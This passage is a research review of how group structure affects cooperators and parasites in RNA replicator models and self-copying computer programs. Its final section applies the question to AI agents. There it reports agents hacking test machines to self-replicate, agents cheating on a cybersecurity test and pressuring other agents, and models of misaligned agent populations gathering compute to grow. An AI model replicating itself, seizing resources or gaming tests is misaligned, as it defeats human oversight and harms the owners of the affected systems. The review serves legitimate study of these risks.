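Here, "favours" means that a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a mutant with no effect on reproduction. The formula assumes that n and m are large, that groups rarely split, and that selection is weak, meaning that the costs and benefits only slightly change how fast individuals reproduce.

Because splitting is rare, each group usually consists entirely of cooperators or entirely of defectors (members that give no help) before it splits. For cooperators to take over the population, a new cooperator's descendants must therefore take over their own group, and then that group's descendants must replace all the others. Under weak selection, the cost of helping lowers the chance of taking over the group in proportion to cn, while the faster growth of cooperative groups raises the chance of replacing the others in proportion to (b − c)m. Cooperators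 have an advantage if (b − c)m is greater than cn, which rearranges to the condition above.

Traulsen and Nowak also extended the model to include migration. Let z be the average number of migrants that a group sends out between its formation and its end. A defector that enters a cooperative group is more likely to take it over than a cooperator that enters a group of defectors. In the weak-selection calculation, each migrant therefore reduces the advantage of cooperative groups by c, from b − c to b − c − zc. As long as z is much smaller than n, the condition becomes

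b/c > 1 + z + n/m

With 100 groups of up to 20 members, the benefit of helping must exceed 1.2 times its cost for cooperation to spread if nobody migrates, and 3.2 times if each group sends out two migrants in its lifetime. Help worth three times its cost would spread without migration but not with two migrants per group. Making the groups smaller would barely compensate, because the maximum group size divided by the number of groups (n/m) adds only 0.2 to the threshold.

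Competition between groups may also be less effective than the formula implies. *The cancellation effect at the group level* points out that existing models of group selection, including Traulsen and Nowak's, assume that every group competes equally with every other. Neighbouring groups often descend from the same group, so if groups mainly replace their neighbours, cooperative groups will often replace one another.

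Simulations support the concern about migration, but they also show that its effect depends on the kind of help. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, even a little migration substantially reduced the division of labour within groups. However, *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) concludes that costly help can spread from rarity at realistic levels of migration if individuals adjust their help to what others do. A replicase that copies every template cannot make this adjustment, but the evolved hosts in Ichihashi's droplets came closer because their replicases discriminated against parasites.

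### How much mutation can temporary droplets withstand?

Parasites can arise by mutation inside a group of cooperators as well as migrate in from other groups. In *Transient Compartmentalization dynamics in the presence of mutations and noise*, Blokhuis, Nghe and colleagues (2019) added mutation to their model of sorted droplets by turning a fixed fraction of ribozyme copies into parasites. This left only two of the model's four outcomes, coexistence and takeover by parasites. Ribozymes could no longer eliminate parasites, and the result no longer depended on which of the two was common at first.

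The simplest case has at most one founder per droplet and parasites that copy as fast as ribozymes. Suppose a fraction u of ribozyme copies become parasites. After the 21.4 doublings that fill a droplet, a droplet founded by a ribozyme contains a share e^(−14.8u) of ribozymes. Applying the model's sorting rule gives these long-run results:

| Copies that become parasites | Ribozymes' share in a droplet founded by a ribozyme | Ribozymes' long-run share of the pool |
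|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | 86% |
| 5% | 48% | 47% |
| 10% | 23% | 21% |
| 15% | 11% | 0% |

In an undivided volume, any of these mutation rates would eventually eliminate the ribozymes. At a mutation rate of 1%, their share would fall by about 14% each round and reach 1% after about 30 rounds. Sorted droplets therefore raise the tolerable mutation rate from zero to almost 15%.

Blokhuis and colleagues express this as a limit on length, similar to Eigen's:

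L ≤ ln s / (εαT)

Here, ε is the error rate per base, αT is the ribozyme's growth rate multiplied by the copying time, and s is the chance that a droplet founded by a ribozyme passes sorting, divided by the chance for a droplet full of parasites. In the example, αT is 14.8 and s is about 9 at the threshold. If every error ruins the ribozyme, its length limit is about 150 bases at an error rate of 0.1% and about 1,500 at 0.01%. Eigen's formula would give a limit of zero, because the ribozyme copies no faster than its mutants.

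Larger founding numbers greatly reduce this tolerance. At λ = 100, the highest tolerable mutation rate in the same model is only about 1%, because chance no longer makes the droplets very different. Faster parasites also lower the limit, since each new mutant multiplies faster than the ribozymes around it.

The effect of the founding number reverses if parasites copy more slowly than ribozymes and nobody sorts the droplets. A ribozyme then benefits from copying faster only when it shares a droplet with parasites. If the founding number is too low, parasites fill their own droplets without competition, while mutation keeps turning ribozymes into parasites.

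Random variation in copying speed matters much less than mutation. Copying a ribozyme of 362 bases takes hundreds of steps, so the random delays in each step mostly average out. Blokhuis and colleagues calculated that this noise changes a droplet's final composition by at most about two percentage points (one standard deviation). When they exaggerated the noise by treating the molecules as only three bases long, the range of conditions in which ribozymes eliminated the parasites grew slightly.

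These limits still depend on sorting. Laurent, Peliti and Lacoste (2019), in *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection*, replaced it with the natural advantage of droplets that contain a replicase. In their model, a single replicase can start copying, and parasites never take over completely. When parasites copy much faster than replicases and each droplet has plentiful nutrients, the replicases' long-run share x satisfies

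x = e^(−λ(1−x))

The right-hand side is the chance that a replicase has no parasites in its droplet. At founding numbers up to 1, only replicases remain. Their share falls to 42% at λ = 1.5, 20% at λ = 2, 6% at λ = 3 and 0.7% at λ = 5. The replicases survive at all these values because the model has infinitely many droplets, but in a small population, chance could easily eliminate them when they are so rare. Laurent and colleagues also left out mutation, so real replicases would do worse.

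### The number, size and mixing of droplets

In *Sustainability of a Compartmentalized Host-Parasite Replicator System under Periodic Washout-Mixing Cycles*, Taro Furubayashi and Norikazu Ichihashi simulated hosts and parasites with both mutation and a finite number of droplets. The parasites copied about five times as fast as the hosts. Each host also had a 0.02% chance of producing a new parasite in every cycle, so a droplet with 60 hosts had a 1.2% chance of producing one. After copying, the simulation replaced some droplets with fresh ones, then repeatedly fused random pairs and divided their contents at random.

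With 100 droplets, the hosts died out under most conditions. With 1,500 or 3,000, they survived at many more levels of dilution and mixing, and with 6,000 they survived under even more conditions. Having more droplets makes chance extinction less likely and gives scarce hosts more empty droplets to enter.

Hosts did best with an intermediate amount of nutrients per droplet. They could survive under more conditions when each droplet had enough nutrients for 20 molecules than when it had enough for five. With enough for 100, parasites took over under most conditions. An infected droplet with more nutrients produces more parasites, which it then releases during mixing. At a fixed nutrient concentration, larger droplets hold more nutrients, so these results are also a rough guide to the effect of droplet size.

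The effect of mixing was less straightforward. With 6,000 droplets, nutrients for 60 molecules and half the droplets replaced in every cycle, survival alternated with extinction as mixing increased:

| Fusions per cycle divided by number of droplets | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Extinction | Hosts reach fresh droplets too slowly to offset dilution |
| 1/2 | Survival | Hosts reach fresh droplets before parasites catch up |
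| 1 | Extinction after about 60 cycles | Parasites reach every droplet that contains hosts |
| 3 | Survival for more than 150 cycles | Repeated fusion and division separates some hosts from parasites |

At the highest level, parasites still became very common for a time, but a few hosts then escaped into empty droplets and the population recovered. This resembles the oscillation in the manual RNA experiments. The recovery is consistent with the extinctions in the stirred reactor, because the simulated droplets mixed only after copying had finished.

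Furubayashi and Ichihashi attribute the survival of RNA in the manual experiments to the huge number of droplets and the relatively small supply of nutrients. The number of droplets is the stronger explanation, because each real droplet had enough nutrients for 1,000 to 10,000 RNA molecules, far more than the amounts at which parasites did well in the simulations. The simulations covered only 500 cycles, with three runs for each set of conditions, so the boundaries between survival and extinction are approximate.

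### When leakage helps

Exchange between compartments can be useful even without parasites. The RNA replicases available in 2019 could copy only chains much shorter than themselves, so researchers proposed making a replicase from short fragments that assemble on their own. Kamimura, Matsubara and colleagues (2019), in *Horizontal transfer between loose compartments stabilizes replication of fragmented ribozymes*, found that such a replicase is unstable in a well-mixed solution.

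In one model, fragments X and Y join to form a catalyst, which copies only free fragments. Suppose there are 60 copies of X and 40 of Y, and 30 pairs have formed. That leaves 30 free copies of X but only 10 of Y, so the catalyst copies X three times as often. The imbalance grows until Y disappears and copying stops.

Dividing protocells can correct this imbalance, but only if there are enough cells and the number of molecules per cell stays within limits, as in the stochastic corrector model. A little leakage removed most of these constraints. In simulations of up to 400,000 divisions, Kamimura and colleagues found that with a transfer rate of 0.01, the fragments coexisted over almost the whole range of cell sizes and population sizes tested.

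Leakage works because the cells specialise. Some become rich in X and others in Y, and each kind supplies the fragment the other lacks. If X-rich cells become too common, they release more X than Y-rich cells need and receive too little Y themselves. The Y-rich cells then grow faster, which restores the balance.

The transfer rate must stay below about 0.02 when the rate constant for copying is 1. At that limit, about a sixth of a cell's molecules leave between divisions, according to the model's approximate equations. With more leakage, the cells behave like a single well-mixed solution, and one fragment takes over. These simulations contained no parasites. Leakage would spread parasites as well as the fragments that cells are missing, so the safe rate could be lower when parasites are present.

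Migration may also help cooperating species. *Multilevel selection favors fragmentation modes that maintain cooperative interactions in multispecies communities* reports simulations in which cooperation persisted despite very high mutation rates and a very large disadvantage to cooperators, when individuals migrated between groups and the rate at which groups split depended on their size. Small new groups also helped, because some started without mutants by chance.

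### Can cooperators eliminate parasites for good?

*Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites* (Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson, 2017) argues that a parasite-free population cannot last. Deletions will keep producing short, fast-copying parasites as long as the sequence that encodes the replicase is at least partly separate from the one the replicase recognises.

A replicator could prevent this if its replicase recognised the entire coding sequence, because any deletion would then prevent copying. But recognising the whole sequence lowers fitness when there are no parasites, so a replicator whose replicase recognises less of it would spread and make the population vulnerable again.

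Koonin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to defences in general. Let q be the parasite's copying rate relative to an undefended host. A defence of strength h divides the parasite's rate by 1 + h and the host's by 1 + αh, where α measures the cost. If both molecules decay equally fast, the defence keeps out a rare parasite only if

(1 + h)/(1 + αh) > q

If a parasite copies five times as fast as the host (q = 5) and the penalty for defence is α = 0.1, the defence strength h must be greater than 8. The defended host then copies at no more than 56% of its normal rate. If α is 0.2 or more, no defence is strong enough against this parasite. Even when a defence works, a host that loses it after the parasites are gone copies almost twice as fast as the defended hosts. Undefended hosts then spread, and parasites can invade again.

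Eric van Nimwegen, who reviewed the paper, agreed that parasite-free states are hard to stabilise but did not think the argument proved this for every possible replicator. He suggested, for example, that perfectly defended replicators might coexist with poorly defended mutants whose parasites make the defence worthwhile. Koonin and colleagues replied that they had not claimed a mathematical proof and saw no evidence that such a system was plausible.

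Van Nimwegen objected more strongly to Koonin and colleagues' use of thermodynamics. They had argued that physical laws set a minimum on the energy needed to recognise parasites, so evolution cannot maintain a perfect defence. He answered that replicators constantly use energy to copy themselves, and that evolution need not minimise this use. They kept the argument but changed "thermodynamic instability" to "evolutionary instability" in several places, including the title. The dispute does not affect the main conclusion, which requires only that defence puts a replicator at some disadvantage and that mutation can separate recognition from the ability to make a replicase.

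Models in which parasites disappear for good usually leave out this supply of mutants. The chromosome simulations of Szilágyi and colleagues and the original model of Blokhuis and colleagues both left it out.

For cooperators that keep producing parasites by mutation, the best realistic outcome is therefore coexistence, which grouping can make possible but does not guarantee. Coexistence is harder without grouping. Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018) analysed well-mixed models in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts* and concluded that parasites and hosts must differ to coevolve stably. A parasite that is merely a host without a working replicase gene does not meet that condition.

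## Does local structure protect self-copying computer programs?

Programs that copy one another acquire parasites as readily as RNA does. Letting programs interact only with their neighbours has saved some populations, but 12 of 20 still died out in the main study of such parasites. In a second system, programs that stole energy stayed in the minority whether or not interactions were local. The programs in these studies are only a few dozen instructions long, far simpler than AI agents built on language models. Unlike the molecules in most chemical models, the programs can evolve the copying procedure itself, along with ways to recognise parasites.

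### Parasites in Tierra

A program is a replicator if running it produces another copy of its instructions. Copying errors act as mutations. In 1991 the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer in which he placed a hand-written replicator. Its descendants competed for processor time and memory, and some became parasites (*Self-replication and Computational Universality*, 2025).

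A normal program in Tierra copied its own instructions to another part of memory. The parasites were short programs that had lost their copying code and ran a neighbour's instead.

An RNA parasite exploits its host differently, because it is a passive template that the replicase copies. Hickinbotham and colleagues also point out that parasitism in Tierra depended on programs accessing memory and processor time allocated to others, and that this access was not truly local. Tierra shows how easily parasites arise among programs, but it is therefore a poor test of whether local interaction restrains them.

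### Stringmol on a grid

Stringmol, the system that Hickinbotham and colleagues used, is closer to RNA. Each program is a string written with a set of 33 characters. Seven are instructions, and the other 26 are the letters A to Z, which do nothing when run but help strings bind. Each letter matches the one 13 places further on, so A matches N and B matches O. The better two strings match, the more likely they are to bind.

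After two strings bind, the program starts running at the end of the binding site on one of them. The original hand-designed program copies its partner one character at a time, then cuts the new string free. A string can be a parasite of one replicator but not of another.

In earlier, well-mixed versions of Stringmol, faster parasites drove the population to extinction. For the 2021 study, the researchers put the strings on a grid of 12,500 squares, where each string could bind only to its eight nearest neighbours. They started each of 20 runs with 100 copies of the original program and planned to follow it for two million time steps. Fast parasites drove 12 populations to extinction early on, and the other eight survived to the end.

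The survivors formed travelling waves like those in Takeuchi and Hogeweg's surface model. As in the model with plus and minus strands, waves protect a population only once they have formed, and here fast parasites could destroy the population before that happened.

The survival rate was 40%, but with only 20 runs, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 20% and 65%. The study also had no well-mixed control, so the evidence that space helped comes from comparison with the earlier experiments. More populations might have survived on a larger grid. Takeuchi and Hogeweg's main grid had about 21 times as many squares, which leaves more room for a few replicators to escape the first parasites.

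### Defences that evolved

In the surviving populations, the replicators changed how they bound and copied other strings. The first change made parasites bind to one another. Early parasites carried only one of the two matching binding sequences, so they could bind to replicators but not to one another. Later replicators bound through working instructions, which match themselves, so a parasite that carried this binding site could also bind to other parasites. If half the strings within its reach were parasites, roughly half of its bindings would be wasted.

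The replicators also became slower. Before copying its partner, a replicator overwrote itself with its own code, a step that Hickinbotham and colleagues call self-scan. This step takes equally long whether the partner is a replicator or a parasite, so it reduces the relative advantage of being short. Suppose that copying takes three time steps per character, a replicator has 40 characters and a parasite has 20. Without self-scan, copying a replicator takes 120 steps and copying a parasite takes 60, so parasites are copied twice as fast. Self-scan adds 120 steps to each, for totals of 240 and 180, so parasites are copied only 1.33 times as fast.

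In the reactions illustrated from one run, the parasite's advantage was larger after self-scan evolved than at the start. An early replicator took 230 steps to copy itself and 188 to copy a parasite, an advantage of 1.22. After self-scan evolved, the counts were 183 and 129, an advantage of 1.42. Both kinds of string had become shorter by then, so self-scan probably limited an advantage that would otherwise have grown more.

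Self-scan also roughly doubled the mutation rate, because the replicator overwrote itself with the same error-prone instruction it used to copy others. Hickinbotham and colleagues count this increase as one of the ways the replicators coped with parasites. However, it follows directly from self-scan, so it may have been a side effect. A higher mutation rate speeds up the search for new defences but also produces more parasites.

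The most specific defence tested the partner's code. Part of the replicator's program now ran on its partner, and copying could begin only if the partner contained an instruction that passed control back. Another copy of the replicator had this instruction, but a parasite that had exploited earlier replicators lacked it, so the reaction ended after 218 steps without copying the parasite. During those steps, the parasite could not bind to any other replicator.

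New parasites soon passed this test, because they were damaged replicators that had kept the required instruction. The replicators then evolved more checks. By 1.5 million steps in the most fully described run, a partner had to pass two more, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions (5.7%) were parasitic. A parasite that carried all the required code was not much shorter than a replicator and had little speed advantage.

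Chemical models usually allow much less change. In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's 2009 model, for example, the replicases could not evolve at all. In Stringmol, the replicators themselves reduced the parasites' advantage, and they had more code to modify than the parasites. A single copying error could also shift the points where later strings bound and separated, rearranging whole sections of a program over several reactions. The first self-scanning replicator arose this way.

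Unlike in most models, nearly all new parasites came directly from replicators, and parasite lineages were short-lived. In the long-running RNA experiments in droplets, however, one parasite lineage persisted and evolved on its own. The hosts in those experiments also evolved to discriminate against parasites, so recognition can evolve in real molecules as well as in programs.

In some runs, the replicators that took over were pairs of short strings that copied each other but could not copy themselves. Each pair, a two-member hypercycle, had evolved from a program that could copy its own kind.

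### How the defences disappeared

Once parasites were rare, the checks brought little benefit and still took time to execute. In the same run, simpler replicators spread between steps 1.5 million and 2 million, and parasites returned. The most common replicator at the end was shorter than its well-defended predecessors, but it still scanned itself.

One of the new parasites exploited this replicator in two steps. First, the parasite still had the code to pass control back, but it made the replicator cut at the wrong place. This broke up the replicator, leaving a short fragment that could not copy itself. Then, when the fragment next bound to the parasite, the two programs together made another copy of the parasite. The population fell as parasites became common again.

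Koonin and colleagues' argument about the burden of defence predicts this cycle. New parasites came from the replicators themselves, so they could still arise after the existing ones had been driven almost to extinction. But Hickinbotham and colleagues describe the loss of defences in detail for only one run, so it is unclear how regularly defences disappear and return.

### Stealing energy

In *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026), self-copying programs emerged from random bytes, with no hand-written ancestor. The researchers filled each of 16,384 places with a random string of 32 bytes and ran the strings as instructions for the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor. In each round, or epoch, they joined programs in pairs, ran both, and separated them again. A program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner with its own code.

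Running an instruction used one unit of energy. Each program received 24 units per epoch and could store up to 255, and the program with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction. An efficient replicator needed only 11 bytes, so a program could copy itself and still store energy. A program could also run STEAL, an instruction that took energy from its partner but lost 20% of it in the transfer.

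Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not steal while copying itself. This is weaker than the cooperation in Stringmol or a hypercycle, where replicators copy others. A non-stealing program erases its partner rather than helping it. The stealing programs contain their own copying code, so they are not parasites in the usual sense.

Stealing remained uncommon even when the researchers paired programs at random from the whole population. They explain this partly by starvation. If a program must make L writes to copy itself and takes δ units with each one, and a fraction α of the stolen energy reaches it, then a pair that starts with ε units each runs out of energy before copying is complete if

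2ε < L(1 + (1 − α)δ)

With ε = 24, L = 11 and α = 0.8, the right-hand side is 46.2 for thefts of 16 units and 81.4 for thefts of 32. The pair has 48 units, so only the larger thefts should cause starvation. In a test without mutation, Jha and colleagues did find much less stealing when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

The formula is only a rough guide because it leaves out stored energy, which can far exceed 24 units, and counts theft from a partner that has nothing left. If the partner starts with 24 units and does not steal back, the transfers can waste at most 4.8 units.

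A wider set of simulations does not fit the starvation explanation well. The share of programs that stole was nearly the same when stealing was 25% efficient (21%) as when it was 95% efficient (20%). It differed more with the size of the theft, from 8% for thefts of 24 units to 30% for thefts of 64. Jha and colleagues conclude that wasted energy alone does not explain why stealing stayed limited.

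Their other explanation is the timing of replication. In a simplified model without mutation, two agents met, and the one with more energy was more likely to replace the other. Suppose that a cooperator and a defector start with 10 units each, and that the cooperator loses 2 units in the meeting while the defector gains 3.5. If their energy is compared after the meeting, the defector wins with probability 13.5/21.5, or 63%. If it is compared before, each has an even chance, and the winner's strategy then occupies both places, regardless of which agent gained energy. Defectors took over when the comparison came after the meeting, and cooperators took over when it came before.

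When the timing could evolve too, cooperators won unless mutual defection increased the total energy, and even then they kept a substantial share. The agents met at random, so an evolving copying procedure can protect cooperation without local structure, at least in this simple model.

One recorded encounter between Z80 programs shows how copying can also serve as a defence. A non-stealing program with 200 units of energy met a partner with 157, which stole 16 units from it twice. Meanwhile, the first program overwrote the start of the partner's stealing loop, which made the partner halt, and then replaced the rest of the partner's code. Unlike the replicators in Stringmol, this program did not check its partner and would have overwritten any other program too.

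### What local pairing changed

Jha and colleagues compared random pairing with a grid on which each program met only its four nearest neighbours. They report the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread among runs:

| Conditions | Effect of local pairing | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Equal energy supply | More complex program structure | 2.81 |
| Equal energy supply | Fewer differences between programs | 7.32 |
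| Energy supply varies by place | More energy at the end | 8.98 |
| Energy supply varies by place | More complex program structure | 3.54 |
| Programs earn energy by solving sums | More joint sums solved | 1.63 |

Researchers usually call a d of 0.8 large, so all five effects are clear. But even a modest difference can produce a very high d if runs at the same setting give nearly identical results. Jha and colleagues used ten runs per setting. The first two effects also overlap, because the study's measure of complexity rises when a population consists of many similar copies of a structured program.

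The five effects do not include a reduction in stealing. When every place supplied the same amount of energy, stealing programs stayed below 20% in the mutation-free test under both kinds of pairing. Local pairing mattered more when some places supplied more energy than others. Efficient replicators then evolved first in the energy-rich areas and spread into the poor ones, while well-mixed populations stayed simple and short of energy.

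Local pairing also didn't always prevent stealing. In a separate experiment on a grid, the researchers fixed each theft at 16 units of energy, always ran the program with more energy first, and added an instruction for sharing energy. Stealing spread through a large part of the population when each program used its own energy for the instructions it ran.

### Who pays for copying?

Local structure had a clearer effect when Jha and colleagues disabled stealing and changed which program supplied the resources for each operation. In the CPU-as-Agent version, the program that ran an instruction supplied them. In the Tape-as-Agent version, they came from the program whose memory the instruction used. Jha and colleagues call the replicators that evolved under these rules CPU-Bound and Tape-Bound.

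Tape-Bound replicators evolved to depend on their partners. One program's processor moved into its partner's code and ran instructions there that wrote back to the first program's memory, so the burden fell on the partner. The researchers describe this as mutualistic because each program could use the other in the same way. The relationship became stable almost only when programs met their neighbours repeatedly.

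Jha and colleagues tested how robust the replicators were by making them 1% of a population of otherwise random programs and running it for a million epochs without mutation. CPU-Bound replicators spread through nearly the whole population under every test condition. Tape-Bound replicators succeeded only if they had evolved with local pairing or very little energy. Those that had evolved with random pairing and plentiful energy broke down into two-byte replicators.

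This suggests that local interaction matters most to replicators that depend on one another. However, the measure of success was crude. The researchers sorted the final programs into two clusters by behaviour and took the share in the larger one. That share is always at least half, and it does not show whether those programs descended from the ones introduced.

These tests also measured which programs won as a population formed, not whether a few stealing programs could invade established cooperators. The test of stealing likewise began with random programs, into which the researchers introduced working replicators and the STEAL instruction separately, each at 1%. Boerlijst and Hogeweg, in contrast, tested whether parasites could invade established spirals.

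### How fast do replicators spread?

Distance slows the spread of any successful program. In *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), self-copying programs emerged from random code both in a well-mixed population and on a grid of 240 by 135 squares. A new replicator typically took over at least half of a well-mixed population of n programs in a time proportional to log n, compared with √n on a square grid.

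A replicator that doubles in number every epoch when mixed would take over half of the 32,400 programs in 14 epochs. On the grid, if it spreads by one square per epoch in every direction, it would take 63. In a population 100 times as large, the times are 21 and about 640 epochs. Increasing the population size therefore delays a takeover far more on a grid than in a well-mixed population, but the delay is the same for a parasite as for a useful replicator, so distance alone does not favour cooperators. Distance also lets several variants coexist for longer, which gives selection between areas more variation to act on.

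In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) found that complete separation can be harmful. They divided 524,288 random programs among 32 grids, each with a different polynomial to calculate. Programs that gave correct answers got more chances to interact, but they still had to evolve their own way of copying themselves.

When programs never interacted across grids, they solved only the simplest polynomials. They did best when 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population, because solutions to easy problems could spread to grids with harder ones. At 50%, they solved fewer of the hard problems. Based on the reported statistics, a run at 5% solved more problems than a run at 50% in about 83% of comparisons, counting ties as half.

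Kamimura and colleagues similarly found that slight leakage between protocells helped fragments coexist. Cicala and colleagues measured problem-solving, not resistance to parasites, so their result does not show that 5% mixing is safe for cooperators. The same exchange could carry a parasite from one grid to all the others.

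## Would locality and grouping protect cooperative AI systems?

AI agents are programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks. People can copy them, and some agents have copied themselves in simplified tests. Locality and grouping could protect cooperation among agents where someone controls who joins a group and closes groups that fail. They would probably protect it much less on an open network. The evidence is indirect because researchers have mostly studied copying, free-riding and the effect of networks separately.

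### How the models map onto AI systems

An agent's behaviour depends on its model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its instructions and any memory files it keeps. An agent is a replicator if its copies inherit these, including whatever makes it different from other agents. An instruction can also be a replicator if the agents that read it pass it on. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built such instructions and measured how well they spread.

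| In the models | In AI systems | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | An agent that copies itself, or that others copy | Developers can change every copy at once |
| Replicator | An instruction that agents pass on | It converts existing agents and creates no new ones |
| Common good | Shared computing power, tools, data or trust | Reading data does not use it up, whereas computing power runs out |
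| Parasite | A copy that uses these and contributes nothing | An agent can contribute in one task and free-ride in the next |
| Compartment | An organisation, a server or a closed network | An agent can belong to several at once |

The parasite is the part of the analogy that fits AI systems least well. Unlike an RNA parasite, an AI that breaks into computers and copies itself there exploits the owners of those computers, and may need no help from other AI systems. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a research prototype of this kind, a computer virus that runs its language model on the processors of the machines it infects. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a closer match. Its list of self-replication risks includes copies that ignore quotas, take up too much of a shared resource and disrupt other services.

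"Cooperative" here also means only that a replicator helps its own group, whose aims may be harmful to everyone else. Any structure that protects cooperation among agents will protect it just as well when they are cooperating on a cyberattack.

### Can AI agents copy themselves?

Palisade Research, a security research group, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that agents broke into test computers and started working copies of a model on them. The success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. In a simulation with unlimited targets, one agent produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, so the number of copies doubled about every 53 minutes. Palisade calls this an upper limit because the test computers had weak defences and real computers would stop most attempts.

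Some of these agents were not replicators in the strict sense, because they could not pass on their own weights. Commercial models such as Claude and GPT had no access to those weights, so in the tests they launched a copy of a different model.

In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported similar experiments with smaller models. Gupta (2026), in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres, Anthropic warns*, writes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could perform many of the steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic expects small models to do so by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. In Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026), Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's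 National Cyber Security Centre, sees some "vendor exaggeration", while the computer scientist Zhengxiong Li finds the results worrying even though they come from controlled tests.

Nobody has yet shown an AI sustaining its own replication under realistic conditions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence speculative and conflicting. This judgement rests on two studies from 2025, one weakly in favour and one weakly against, so it does not reflect the 2026 results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, likewise found that deployed AI systems did not consistently show the capabilities needed to escape human control.

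Palisade notes that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But an agent may also copy itself because its task seems to call for it. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) evaluated more than 20 agents and found significant risks of self-replication under realistic operating pressures. The equations for parasites apply to anything that leaves more copies than its neighbours, whether or not it is inclined to spread.

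### Do AI agents free-ride?

Researchers usually test free-riding with a public goods game. Each of N agents receives e units and decides how many to contribute to a common project. The project multiplies the total by α and divides it equally. If agent i contributes cᵢ, it ends up with

e − cᵢ + α(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N)/N

With four agents and α = 1.6, each unit contributed produces 1.6 units for the group but returns only 0.4 to the contributor. Each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, even though the group as a whole does best when everyone contributes everything.

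*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, tend to become free-riders in such games. The agents could also punish or reward one another. Language models can therefore become free-riders without generations of selection, since they may work out the profitable choice for themselves.

Random grouping would also not be enough with these payoffs. A contributor loses 0.6 units on each unit it gives, so contributing is strongly altruistic in the sense used for Wilson's trait groups. A smaller group reduces the loss if α stays the same. With two agents instead of four, the contributor would lose 0.2 units on each unit it gives.

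AI agents sometimes accept losses for one another. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked the software company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some of these agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task but gave the others useful information. Many had little to lose. Recruiting agents looked for others with little of their budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them. In group-selection models, this corresponds to a small loss to the helper and a large benefit to the group.

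However, selection can act on free-riding only if copies inherit the tendency through their weights, instructions or memory, and a choice made in one game may not be heritable. If every agent has the same weights and free-rides only when the payoffs favour it, changing the payoffs will reduce free-riding more than sorting the agents will.

### A population threshold for takeoff

The parasite models ask which replicators win. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask whether a population of agents grows at all. They consider misaligned agents, which pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and suppose that these agents try to gain computing resources and use them to run more agents. Let N be the number of agents, τ the length of one attempt and μ the fraction of agents lost in that time. If a joint attempt succeeds, it adds κ new agents for each existing one. The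 expected population then changes as follows:

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

Here p(N) is the chance that an attempt by N collaborating agents succeeds. The population grows when p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If the agents worked independently, each with a fixed chance of success, the rates at which the population gained and lost agents per member would not depend on its size.

Collaboration makes p depend on N. Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through branching possibilities. Each further level of the search resolves a constant fraction of the remaining failures, but the work required grows exponentially with depth. If the group's useful work is proportional to its size, then

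p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate measured in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the threshold:

N_crit = N₀[(1 − p₀)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β)

In their example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. Each doubling of the group reduces the failure rate by only 2.4%, but a group of about 463 agents still reaches the threshold. A group of 16 therefore shrinks while a group of 500 grows, even though each agent's abilities are the same. Ecologists call this kind of size threshold a strong Allee effect. The replicase in the simplest RNA model had a similar threshold.

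Small isolated groups would therefore help contain such a population. A single group of 10,000 agents would succeed in about 28% of attempts and grow, while the same agents split into 625 isolated groups of 16 would be expected to decline. But the equation describes averages, and chance matters when a whole group's growth depends on one attempt. If κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, a success multiplies the group by 1.8 and a failure by 0.8. A group of 16 has about one chance in 620 of starting with three successes in a row, which would bring it to 93 agents, so about one of the 625 groups would be expected to do so.

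Isolation also hinders useful collaboration. If a shared service needs hundreds of cooperative agents, groups of 16 will fail to sustain it even without parasites. An RNA replicase alone in a droplet had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Crawley and Tanaka's model contains no free-riders. Adding them would not harm the other agents, because the model assumes that resources never run short, but they would do harm once capacity ran out. Suppose there is room for 1,000 agents and only contributors add to the search. When free-riders occupy more than 537 places, fewer than 463 contributors remain, and the whole population starts to decline. The well-mixed replicase collapses in the same way, but here the collapse would remove a dangerous population.

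The figure of 463 is an illustration, not an estimate for any real system. Crawley and Tanaka fitted β to results OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and found values from 0.025 to 0.069 on a test of software security. With the other numbers unchanged, those values would put the threshold anywhere from about 1,800 agents down to about 90. The test also didn't measure the effect of adding agents to a population. If agents in large groups get in one another's way, there may be an upper threshold too. In one version of the model, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 agents grow.

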